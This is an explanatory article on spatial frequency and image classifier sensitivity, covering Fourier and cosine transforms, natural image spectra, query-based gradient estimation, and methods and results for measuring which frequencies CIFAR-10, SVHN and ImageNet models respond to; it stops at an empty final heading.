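# Spectral bias and the frequency profile of image classifier sensitivity

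## What are spatial frequency, input sensitivity and a query attack?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most research on how classifiers fail uses two public collections of labeled photographs: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and images that researchers usually crop to 224 × 224. Small changes to a picture can change a classifier's scores, and the size of the effect depends partly on whether the change is smooth, like a faint shadow across the whole scene, or fine, like film grain. A classifier's frequency profile describes how its sensitivity varies from smooth changes to fine ones. The profile differs between datasets, network designs and training methods. It matters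 for security because an attacker who knows which kind of change has the most effect can try that kind first.

### Images as sums of waves

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats across the image, in cycles per image. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The row of eight pixels at the bottom of this table is the sum of the three rows above it (with the slow wave rounded to whole numbers):

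| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (0 cycles) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow wave (1 cycle) | 20 | 14 | 0 | −14 | −20 | −14 | 0 | 14 |
| Fastest alternation (4 cycles) | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| The row itself | 125 | 109 | 105 | 81 | 85 | 81 | 105 | 109 |

Three waves are enough for this example, but a general row of eight pixels takes eight numbers to describe: its average, the amplitudes of a sine and a cosine at each of one, two and three cycles, and the amplitude of the alternation at four cycles. The fastest possible pattern changes at every pixel and so takes two pixels per cycle, which means a row of N pixels has no frequency above N/2 cycles.

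The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) is the recipe that finds these numbers. For pixel values x₀ to x_{N−1} it computes, for each whole number k,

X_k = (1/√N) · Σₙ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N),

where i is the square root of −1 and the exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine that complete k cycles across the row. The size of X_k gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the wave's position. For a picture, one applies the transform along the rows and then along the columns, so that each wave has a horizontal count and a vertical count; a wave with both is a set of diagonal stripes.

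Much of the work on attacks uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a close relative of the Fourier transform that needs only cosines and real numbers. JPEG compression uses it too. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) uses a version in which the wave with index j on a row of d pixels has the value cos[π(i + ½)j/d] at pixel i, where i is now the pixel's position, counted from zero. The angle inside the cosine grows by πj from the left edge of the image to the right, and a full cycle is 2π, so DCT index j corresponds to j/2 cycles per image. Index 1 is half a cycle, a single slope from bright to dark. In an image 224 pixels wide, the highest index is 223, which is 111.5 cycles (roughly 112), and a cutoff at index 28 is at about 14 cycles.

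With the right scaling, both transforms preserve squared length, meaning that the squares of the pixel values add up to the same total as the squares of the wave strengths. In the table, the squares of the bottom row sum to 81,784, and those of the three waves sum to 80,000, 1,584 and 200, which also total 81,784. We can therefore speak of the share of an image, or of a change to an image, that lies below some frequency.

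### The spectrum of natural images

Photographs spread that total unevenly. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, digitized six outdoor scenes without buildings or roads. The strength of the waves fell roughly as one over frequency, so their power, which is strength squared, fell roughly as one over frequency squared. At that rate, a wave of 100 cycles has a ten-thousandth of the power of a wave of one cycle. Six pictures are a small sample, and Field expected exceptions such as a field of grass or the night sky, but later work supports the pattern. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in the review *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, give a power law 1/f^p with p typically near 2, and *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at the low-frequency end for patches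 of a single photograph.

The exponent differs slightly from 2. Physicists write the law as 1/k^(2−η), where k is frequency, as in *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008). For one well-known set of images, the vision researcher Daniel Ruderman found η = 0.19, which gives an exponent of 1.81. When Ruderman reduced every gray-scale picture in the set to pure black and white, η rose only to 0.20. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes this experiment as a sign that the scaling is robust.

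The reason photographs behave this way is less settled. One common explanation is that the visual world has no preferred scale, so zooming in or out leaves its statistics unchanged. Zooming rescales the frequency axis, and only a power law keeps its shape when that happens. Another explanation is based on edges, which themselves have a 1/f² spectrum. A third, which *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) adopts, treats a picture as a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. For classifiers, the cause matters less than one consequence, which is that neighboring pixels tend to have similar values.

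The law also affects what people mean by "high-frequency". Each time the frequency doubles, the number of distinct two-dimensional waves in the band quadruples. In a natural image, each of those waves has about a quarter of the power, so every band has about the same total power. Random noise independent from pixel to pixel has equal power in every wave, so about three quarters of its power is in waves whose horizontal or vertical count is above half the maximum. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) therefore use "high" and "low" relative to natural images, which makes pixel noise a high-frequency corruption even though its spectrum is flat.

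### Sensitivity and adversarial perturbations

The loss measures how wrong a classifier is on a given picture, and it rises as the score for the correct class falls relative to the others. The input gradient, g, is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Adding a small change δ to the picture raises the loss by about the inner product of g and δ, which is the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of δ. Like a picture, g can be split into waves, and the strength of each wave in g shows how fast the loss responds to a small amount of that wave in the picture. This holds only for small changes, because a large wave can move the picture to a region where the gradient is different.

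An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has chosen to make the classifier err. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. "Small" needs a measure, and two are standard:

- The ℓ2 size is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value.

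A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts every one of them by 0.01, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of about 3.9. Shifting a single value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 on both measures. The choice of limit also changes which step raises the loss fastest. Under the standard rule, set out by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) in *Prior Convictions*, that step follows the gradient itself under an ℓ2 limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit it follows the gradient's signs, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. Taking signs alters the frequency content, since the sign of a smooth wave is a square wave, whose sharp edges contain higher frequencies. Frequency results found under one limit therefore can't be assumed to hold under the other.

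Attackers differ in what they can observe. With white-box access they know the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the input gradient directly. With black-box access they can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks by what comes back: in a score-based attack the attacker receives confidence scores, and in a decision-based attack only the final label. Both are query attacks, and their cost is the number of inputs submitted. (A further option is to build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target.)

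Adversarial training is a defense in which the developer perturbs inputs during training to raise the model's loss, keeping each perturbation within a size limit, and trains the model to label the perturbed inputs correctly. NIST counts it among the few defenses that have held up against strong attacks, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Estimating a slope from two queries

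A score-based attacker can work out the input gradient from the outside. The scores are enough to compute a loss, so two queries give two losses, and their difference gives a slope. For a direction v of length one and a small step h,

slope along v ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x)] / h.

If the loss is 0.500 on the original picture and 0.512 after a step of h = 0.01 along v, the slope, which is the inner product of the input gradient with v, is about 1.2. A smaller h gives a better approximation in principle, but if h is too small, rounding and noise in the returned scores are larger than the difference in loss.

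The attacker can choose v. If v changes a single pixel value, the slope is one entry of the gradient, and if v is a wave, the slope is the gradient's component along that wave. Either measurement takes two queries. Some attacks choose v only from low frequencies.

Estimating the whole gradient one pixel value at a time takes many queries. The classifier Inception-v3 takes color images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values. Each value needs its own query, and all of them share the query on the unaltered picture, so Ilyas and colleagues count 268,204 queries for one gradient at one point. A more accurate version steps both forward and backward along v and divides the difference by 2h. It needs two queries per value, and *ZOO* (2017), which introduced this style of attack on neural networks, gives the total as 536,406. For a smaller image, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*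 (2023) gives 120,001 queries for the one-sided method and 240,000 for the two-sided one. At 20 milliseconds a query, the two-sided estimate for Inception-v3 takes about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of such steps. *ZOO* uses fewer queries per step by updating only a few pixel values at a time.

Guo and colleagues reported that white-box attacks on an ImageNet model can need as few as 10 gradient computations, while black-box attacks of the time needed on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 queries. The gap has since narrowed, and NIST describes recent query attacks as typically needing fewer than 1,000 queries.

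Such savings are possible because an attacker does not need the exact gradient. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed ImageNet images with a single step under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. About 60% of all the signs were therefore correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing. More than 60% of the images were then misclassified, because the effects of this slight agreement with the gradient add up over many thousands of pixel values.

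A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, not the loss. A small step almost always leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker usually learns nothing about the slope of the loss from two queries. These attacks therefore have to work close to the boundary between two classes, where a small step can change the label.

### Two meanings of frequency

So far, frequency has meant image frequency, a property of a picture or of a change to a picture. In research on how networks learn, the word can also mean function frequency, which describes how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes. For example, fading one photograph into another traces a straight line through the space of possible images. The classifier's output along that line has low function frequency if it changes gradually and high function frequency if it rises and falls many times. Spectral bias, the tendency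 of networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, concerns function frequency.

Image frequency and function frequency can differ completely. Suppose a classifier's score for the eight-pixel row is the strength of the fastest alternation. The score responds only to the highest image frequency, but it rises linearly as the alternation grows, so it is a very smooth function. Now suppose the score instead oscillates rapidly as the row's average brightness increases. It depends only on image frequency zero, but its function frequency is high. Showing that a network tends to learn smooth functions therefore doesn't show that it is most sensitive to smooth changes in the image. That conclusion also requires some fact about the data or the architecture that connects the two.

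Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, keep the two notions apart explicitly, and in one of their experiments both appear in a single formula. They disturb the training labels by an amount proportional to

1 + sin(2πf⟨X, F_k⟩),

where X is the image, F_k is a wave pattern of image frequency k, and the angle brackets are the inner product. Here k says which pattern in the picture matters, and f says how fast the label disturbance oscillates as the amount of that pattern increases. An experimenter can set either one without touching the other.

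Function frequency is also much harder to measure than spatial frequency. An image has only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand values, so a computer can compute its Fourier transform almost instantly. The classifier is a function of all those values, and its Fourier transform would require samples on a grid over the whole space of images. Even with only two sample points per pixel value, a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, would require 2^3072 evaluations, a number with 925 digits. Researchers who study function frequency in real classifiers therefore use indirect measures, such as the label disturbance above or the classifier's outputs at 50 to 100 points along a line between two images.

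## How is a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency measured?

To measure a frequency profile, an experimenter adds a signal to an image at a chosen frequency, or removes the image's existing content at that frequency, and records how the classifier's output changes. Methods also differ in the size of the change, in whether it is random or chosen to do the most damage, and in how they combine results over many waves. Because of these differences, two correct measurements of the same network can place its peak sensitivity at different frequencies.

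### Adding one wave at a time

The Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues follows a short recipe:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j), with i cycles in one direction and j in the other. Build the wave U that contains only this frequency and scale it to an ℓ2 length of one.
2. For each image X, pick a sign s at random, +1 or −1, and form X + s·v·U, where v is the chosen size. In a color image, do this independently for red, green and blue.
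3. Classify the perturbed images and enter the error rate in cell (i, j) of the grid.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies.

Flipping the sign swaps the bright and dark stripes. Cells on opposite sides of the center represent the same stripes, so a CIFAR-10 map of 32 × 32 cells has 514 distinct waves. Yin and colleagues used v = 4 and 1,000 test images for CIFAR-10, so the map requires at least 514,000 classifications. For ImageNet, they used v = 15.7 and the whole validation set of 50,000 images. They show only the central 63 × 63 cells of the ImageNet map, which require about 99 million classifications.

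Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, independently drew a similar map with an ℓ∞ limit. They added the same wave to every color channel, with a fixed position instead of a random sign, and clipped the result to the valid range of pixel values. They ran one random batch of images through the network with and without the wave and recorded the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changed. The limit was 10/255 for CIFAR-10, 20/255 for ImageNet and 30/255 for simpler datasets such as MNIST's handwritten digits. As a control, they changed single pixels by the full brightness range, and almost no predictions changed. They were looking for a single wave that fools a network on many images, an attack that a later section covers.

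The fool ratio counts every changed prediction, including a change from a wrong class to the right one, so it requires no correct labels. An error rate counts only wrong answers, including mistakes the network also makes on the unaltered pictures.

For single waves, the choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ has little effect on the shape of the profile. A wave of amplitude a on a channel of N × N pixels has an ℓ2 length of about aN/√2 at nearly every frequency, so fixing one measure almost fixes the other. The size of the wave has more effect. If v applies to each color channel separately, as the definition suggests, the CIFAR-10 waves of Yin and colleagues have an amplitude of about 45/255, which is 4.5 times the limit that Tsuzuku and Sato used. For ImageNet the values are closer, at about 25/255 for Yin and colleagues and 20/255 for Tsuzuku and Sato. Large waves can hide a peak because the map is nearly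 flat wherever most images are misclassified, even if the network would fail at much smaller amplitudes at some of those frequencies than at others.

### Transforming the input gradient

As the added wave shrinks, its effect on the loss approaches a slope, and the input gradient g contains the slopes for all waves at once. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the Fourier transform of g is exactly the gradient with respect to the picture's wave strengths. Let F be the Fourier transform, scaled to preserve squared length, and let z = Fx be the wave strengths of picture x, so that x = F⁻¹z. By the chain rule,

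∂L/∂z = (F⁻¹)\* g,

where the star marks the adjoint, which is the transpose with each complex number replaced by its conjugate. A transform with this scaling is unitary, meaning that its adjoint equals its inverse. The adjoint of F⁻¹ is therefore F itself, and

∂L/∂z = F g.

The same argument covers the cosine transform with the same kind of scaling.

A full transform of the gradient has as many entries as there are waves, so Krishnamachari and colleagues condense it into a profile over rings. They average the gradient over the three color channels, transform it, and square the strength of each wave to get its power P(u, v). They then round each wave's distance r(u, v) from frequency zero to a whole number and compute, for each ring k,

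P_k = (sum of P(u, v) where r(u, v) = k) / (sum of P(u, v) where r(u, v) ≥ 1).

The final profile is the average over many images, 1,000 in the experiments. Each image needs one gradient calculation, so the method takes far less computation than a heat map.

P_k is a share, so two networks can have identical profiles even if one has a gradient ten times as long and is much easier to fool. It also excludes frequency zero, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to overall brightness. Averaging the channels first removes some sensitivity to color as well. If the loss rises when red gets brighter and falls equally fast when green does, the two effects cancel.

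The spectrum of g concerns image frequency, while the spectrum of the network as a function of pixel values concerns function frequency. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) gives the two spectra different names.

A related method measures the frequencies in finished adversarial perturbations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard white-box attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient and brings the perturbation back within the size limit after each step. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, keep the PGD perturbations that change a correct prediction, compute the power spectrum of each color channel, average the three spectra and normalize the result. Unlike Krishnamachari and colleagues, they square before averaging over channels, so opposite changes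 in different channels don't cancel. They mainly used an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, but other sizes, an ℓ2 limit and a one-step attack gave very similar profiles. Yin and colleagues warn that such spectra depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. An attack's spectrum shows which frequencies it used, but the network may be just as easy to fool at frequencies that the attack didn't use.

### Distance to the decision boundary

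The decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest score. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measure how far an image is from this boundary when only certain waves may change. For a set of perturbations S,

margin of x in S = the smallest ‖δ‖₂, with δ in S, for which x + δ gets a different predicted class from x.

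A small margin means high sensitivity. Each S consists of a square block of DCT waves, and the blocks run along the diagonal of the frequency grid from low to high frequency. For ImageNet, the blocks are 16 × 16 and do not overlap, so the lowest covers 0 to 7.5 cycles in each direction and the highest covers 104 to 111.5. For CIFAR-10, the blocks are 8 × 8, and each starts two indices after the previous one.

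To find the margin, the researchers use an algorithm called DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps toward it. They let pixel values leave the valid range because they are measuring a distance and don't need a plausible picture. The result approximates the true minimum distance.

For a linear classifier, the margin is exactly the score difference at x divided by the length of the part of the gradient that lies in S. A longer gradient within a block therefore means a shorter distance to the boundary. Real networks are nonlinear, and the boundary can be much farther away than the range over which the gradient is accurate, so the gradient and margin measures can differ.

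Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the two classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it. In a random three-dimensional subspace of the full space, the median was about 28. Differences in margin are therefore harder to see in subspaces that do not line up with the features a network uses. On real images, margins did not differ across a random set of directions, but they did differ across the DCT blocks for some datasets.

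### Filters, learned masks and band-limited noise

A filtering test removes a band of frequencies from the images and measures the classifier's remaining accuracy. Krishnamachari and colleagues keep only the frequencies within a chosen radius of zero and test a network trained on unfiltered images. Yin and colleagues instead trained and tested models on filtered ImageNet images. Their experiment shows how much information about the class a band contains, whether or not a network trained on unfiltered images uses it.

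Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on either ordinary images or images filtered to keep only frequencies up to 7.5 cycles in each direction, then tested them on the other kind. A DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary images had an accuracy of 93.03% on ordinary images and 27.45% on filtered ones. The same design trained only on filtered images still scored 89.67% on ordinary ones. The first network therefore depended heavily on fine detail, though it could have done almost as well without it. VGG-19 and ResNet-18, also trained on ordinary images, scored 61.4% and 46.99% on filtered ones, so networks trained on the same data differ in how much they depend on fine detail.

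Accuracy may drop after filtering because the images have lost information the network needs, or because they are unlike the images it was trained on. The 89.67% result suggests that the second cause has a large effect here, because the filtered images still contained enough information for high accuracy.

Instead of choosing the filter by hand, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, let an optimizer find it. They freeze a trained network and multiply each wave in the input by an adjustable number, one per frequency. The optimizer then minimizes

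Σ exp([L(masked image) − L(original image)]²) + λ · (sum of the absolute mask values).

The first term penalizes any change in the loss, and the second pushes the mask toward zero. The frequencies that survive are enough for the network's usual performance. The researchers learned masks for a whole validation set and for single images, using gray-scale pictures from five ImageNet classes. The network remained accurate on the masked pictures, although people could not recognize them. A zero in the mask is weaker evidence than a surviving frequency, because two bands may contain the same information and the optimizer may keep only one. A zero also does not show that the network would ignore new content added at that frequency.

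In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues adapted critical-band masking, a technique from hearing research, to give people and networks the same test. They converted ImageNet pictures to gray and reduced the contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels out of range. Then they added noise made of random waves from one of seven bands, each an octave wide (the top frequency is twice the bottom one), with centers from 1.75 to 112 cycles. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy on a 16-way classification task fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds to get a center frequency, a width and a peak sensitivity.

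The methods compare as follows:

| Measure | Average or worst case | Size of change | Added or existing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (error or fool ratio) | Average over images, one wave at a time | Fixed, often large | Added |
| Gradient spectrum | Worst direction for a tiny ℓ2 step | Vanishingly small | Added |
| Spectrum of PGD perturbations | Approximate worst case | Small, within a limit | Added |
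| Distance to the boundary | Approximate worst case within a block | As large as needed | Added |
| Band-limited noise | Average over random noise | Usually large | Added |
| Filtering | One fixed change per image | Usually large | Existing |
| Learned mask | Smallest sufficient set the optimizer finds | Usually large | Existing |

### Per wave, per ring or per octave

Even with identical data, the way of adding up the power can move the peak. Consider an invented gradient whose power per wave at radius r is

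1 / (1 + (r/20)²).

This falls steadily as r grows. But a ring of radius r contains about 2πr waves, so the total on the ring is proportional to

r / (1 + (r/20)²),

which rises until r = 20 and then falls:

| Radius r (cycles) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per wave | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Ring total (relative) | 1.0 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

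These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real classifier. The same gradient is "low-frequency" when power is measured per wave and "mid-frequency" when it is measured per ring. Adding up the power in each octave makes it "high-frequency", because each octave covers twice as many rings as the one below. Of the power up to 112 cycles, about 20% is between 14 and 28 cycles, 31% between 28 and 56, and 37% between 56 and 112.

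Each of the three totals is correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Suppose a small perturbation has a fixed ℓ2 length ε and may use only the waves in one band. An attacker who knows the gradient can raise the loss by about ε times the square root of the band's total power. Random noise spread evenly over the band typically changes the loss by ε times the square root of its average power per wave. A wide band therefore lets an attacker raise the loss more, but does not by itself increase the effect of random noise.

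A heat map tests one wave at a time, so for small waves it follows the power per wave. The DCT blocks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues all contain the same number of waves, so margins computed from them can also be compared with a per-wave profile. P_k, however, is the total over a ring, and larger rings contain more waves. Even a gradient with equal power in every wave would give a P_k that rises in proportion to k, up to the largest ring that fits inside the frequency grid, so part of any rise in a ring profile comes from the number of waves in each ring.

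A sensitivity measurement that uses filtered noise depends on whether the experimenter sets the noise's strength before or after filtering. Yin and colleagues rescale their CIFAR-10 noise to an ℓ2 norm of 8 after filtering, and Subramanian and colleagues use the same noise power in every band. Both procedures test the average sensitivity per wave. *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives a formula that filters Gaussian noise through square rings of equal width, with no rescaling afterward. Used as written, the formula puts 19 times as much noise power into the ring centered at 95% of the maximum frequency as into the one centered at 5%, because the outer ring contains 19 times as many waves. Accuracy could fall toward high frequencies even in a network that is equally sensitive to every wave.

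It is not always clear from a paper whether a profile shows sums or averages. Shao and colleagues describe their spectra as radial sums in the results section but as rotational averages in the methods section. In the example above, that difference alone would move the peak from the lowest frequencies to 20 cycles.

### Sensitivity and reliance

Here, sensitivity means a classifier's response to content added at a given frequency, and reliance means its dependence on content already in the image. The literature often uses the two words interchangeably. For example, Shao and colleagues call the spectrum of an attack a "reliance profile", although it measures sensitivity by this definition.

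A classifier can be more sensitive to one frequency but rely more on another. Suppose a linear classifier's score is 0.1 times the strength of a slow wave plus 1 times the strength of a fast wave, and a typical picture has a slow wave of strength 20 and a fast wave of strength 0.5. Adding one unit of the slow wave raises the score by 0.1, and adding one unit of the fast wave raises it by 1, so the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the fast wave. However, deleting the slow wave lowers the score by 2, while deleting the fast wave lowers it by only 0.5, so the classifier relies more on the slow wave.

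In a linear classifier, deleting a wave changes the output by the classifier's slope along that wave multiplied by the wave's strength in the picture. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so filtering results give those frequencies more weight than a gradient spectrum does. Deep networks are not linear, so this rule is only a guide for them. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested some of their networks with several measures, and on CIFAR-10 the gradient spectrum, single-wave noise and low-pass filtering all indicated dependence on the higher frequencies. The measures can therefore agree, but this needs to be checked before one is used in place of another. The choice of measure also matters in studies of people, since Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies and masking them with noise give different results in human observers.

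### What a measurement should report

A reader can compare two profiles only if both studies give the following details:

- The norm, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and whether it applies to each color channel or to the whole image. The choice matters most for attacks that use many waves at once.
- The size of the change and the range of pixel values. Several sizes are better than one, because a single large size can saturate the error rate and a single small one may change no predictions.
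- The image resolution, with frequencies in cycles per image. Sixteen cycles is the fastest horizontal or vertical wave in a CIFAR-10 image but only a seventh of the maximum in a 224-pixel ImageNet image, so "high-frequency" on its own is ambiguous. Resizing, conversion to gray and reduced contrast belong here too.
- The displayed range and the layout of the axes. The ImageNet heat maps of Yin and colleagues stop at 31 cycles in each direction, out of a possible 112, and contain about 8% of all cells. They put low frequencies at the center, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato put high frequencies there, so a bright center has opposite meanings in the two papers.
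- The normalization: power per wave, per ring or per octave, as a share or in absolute terms, with or without frequency zero, and with the color channels averaged before or after squaring. For noise, it includes whether the experimenter set the strength before or after filtering.

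## Which frequencies are standard classifiers most sensitive to?

The frequencies a standard classifier is most sensitive to depend mainly on its training dataset. A standard classifier is one trained on ordinary labeled images, with no attempt to make it robust. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 respond most to high frequencies (fine detail), while those trained on a dataset of house numbers respond most to low frequencies (smooth changes). ImageNet models respond to a wide range of frequencies, usually with a peak in the middle. Architecture also affects the profile, although measurements for transformers do not yet agree.

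### Profiles by dataset

Krishnamachari and colleagues compared the gradient spectra of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, across datasets. On CIFAR-10, the spectrum peaked at high frequencies. Models for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and images of the same size, gave similar results. On SVHN, which contains 32 × 32 photographs of digits from house numbers, the spectrum peaked at low frequencies. The ImageNet model responded across most of the range and most strongly in the middle. Each profile varied little from one image to the next.

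These spectra show ring totals, which favor high frequencies. The SVHN peak is at low frequencies despite this, but the CIFAR-10 peak needs checking against single waves. When Krishnamachari and colleagues added single waves of ℓ2 norm 4, the CIFAR-10 model made the most errors at middle to high frequencies and the SVHN model at low to middle ones. Yin and colleagues found that Wide ResNet-28-10, a different convolutional design, was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on CIFAR-10. These single-wave tests suggest that CIFAR-10 models are sensitive to middle as well as high frequencies.

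The datasets also differ in how much damage a typical wave does. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a wave at each frequency in turn and averaged the accuracy of the standard models over all of them:

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Waves of ℓ2 size 3 | Waves of ℓ2 size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.4% | 81.9% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 40.8% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 22.3% | 14.9% |

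A wave of size 4 lowers the SVHN model's accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and the CIFAR-10 model's by 63. An MNIST classifier may be hardly sensitive to waves of any frequency. For each of four MNIST networks, Tsuzuku and Sato picked the wave that changed the most predictions. At an amplitude of 30/255, that wave changed at most 0.4% of predictions for three of the networks, but 90.2% for the fourth, a Wide ResNet.

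Low-pass filtering measures reliance rather than sensitivity, but it shows the same difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krishnamachari and colleagues kept only the frequencies up to 5 cycles in CIFAR-10 images, a little under a third of the 16 along each axis. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%, where chance is 10%. The accuracy of three other convolutional architectures fell to between 16% and 24%. They kept a similar share of the range, 37 of 112 cycles, for a ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet classes, and its accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 77.2%.

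This contrast may come partly from the difference in image size. The highest frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image count as low in a 224-pixel image, so a CIFAR-10 profile could resemble the start of an ImageNet profile, cut off before the decline. But SVHN images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images and give the reverse profile, so the content of the training data must also matter. A later section examines how.

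### Two ImageNet maps that seem to disagree

Yin and colleagues described both their standard ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, and their CIFAR-10 model as highly sensitive to added waves "in all but the lowest frequencies". Tsuzuku and Sato tested four ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and reported that they were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high-frequency noise. Read literally, the two descriptions disagree about whether standard ImageNet networks are highly sensitive to the highest frequencies.

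The two groups examined different parts of the frequency grid. The first description is based on the cropped map, which stops at 31 of the 112 cycles in each direction. Tsuzuku and Sato mapped the whole grid and found that the fool ratio drops again toward the highest frequencies. The results are consistent in the region both maps cover, where the lowest frequencies do the least damage.

Yin and colleagues also map the full grid in an appendix, but with much stronger waves. The waves had an ℓ2 norm of 40, which is an amplitude of about 64/255 if the norm applies to each color channel. Waves this strong caused an error rate of at least 95% over a large area around frequency zero, so the map doesn't show where sensitivity peaks, though it is compatible with a decline near the edge of the grid.

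The gradient profile from Krishnamachari and colleagues fits the same picture once we convert its ring totals to power per wave. Let T(k) be the total power on ring k and p(k) the average power of a single wave there. The ring contains about 2πk waves, so p(k) ≈ T(k)/(2πk). Suppose T is largest at ring m. Then for any larger ring k that still fits inside the grid,

p(k) ≈ T(k)/(2πk) ≤ T(m)/(2πk) < T(m)/(2πm) ≈ p(m).

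If the ring totals peak at a middle frequency, no higher-frequency ring has as much power per wave as the peak ring. The single waves that classifiers are most sensitive to therefore lie at or below that peak. This is roughly consistent with Tsuzuku and Sato, who tested single waves and described ImageNet networks as sensitive to "low and middle-frequency" noise.

### Profiles by architecture

Krishnamachari and colleagues also took ready-trained ImageNet models from a public library and computed their gradient spectra:

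- Inception-v3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low frequencies than the others.
- ResNet-18, MixNet and Big Transfer (BiT), all convolutional, responded across the spectrum, with a decline at the high end.
- The vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, responded to middle and high frequencies.

Another group of popular convolutional designs had similar profiles. Architecture may not explain all the differences between models, because pretrained models also differ in how their developers trained them. BiT, for example, is mainly a recipe for pretraining on very large datasets.

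Networks trained on the same data differ in how strongly they respond to perturbations, as well as in which frequencies affect them most. On CIFAR-10, with an amplitude of 10/255, the most effective single wave that Tsuzuku and Sato found changed 50.7% of a DenseNet's predictions and 82.3% of a Wide ResNet's. Random noise under the same limit changed between 5% and 8%.

A more recent comparison reaches nearly the opposite result for transformers. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked each image with PGD under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, then passed the attacked image through a low-pass filter, raising the cutoff step by step. Raising the cutoff restores detail that helps the classifier but also lets through more of the perturbation.

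For four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero. At low cutoffs, accuracy was almost the same on attacked and unattacked images, so the low-frequency part of the perturbation did little harm. For three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. Even at the low end, their accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on unattacked ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with three other attacks.

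Transformers are sensitive to middle and high frequencies by the gradient measure, but vulnerable at low and middle frequencies by the filtered-attack measure. The gradient measure uses the slope at the unaltered picture, while the filtered-attack measure uses the effect of a full-sized attack after a filter has also blurred the picture.

The choice of frequency axis may also affect this comparison. ViT-B/16 normally takes 224-pixel images. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to that size leaves its cycle counts unchanged but raises the maximum from 16 to 112 cycles per image, so the finest original detail is about a seventh of the way up the range. "Low and middle" on that scale would include everything that counts as high in a 32-pixel image. There is no good basis for a general rule that transformers are sensitive to lower or higher frequencies than convolutional networks until someone measures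 both with the same method, dataset and training recipe.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

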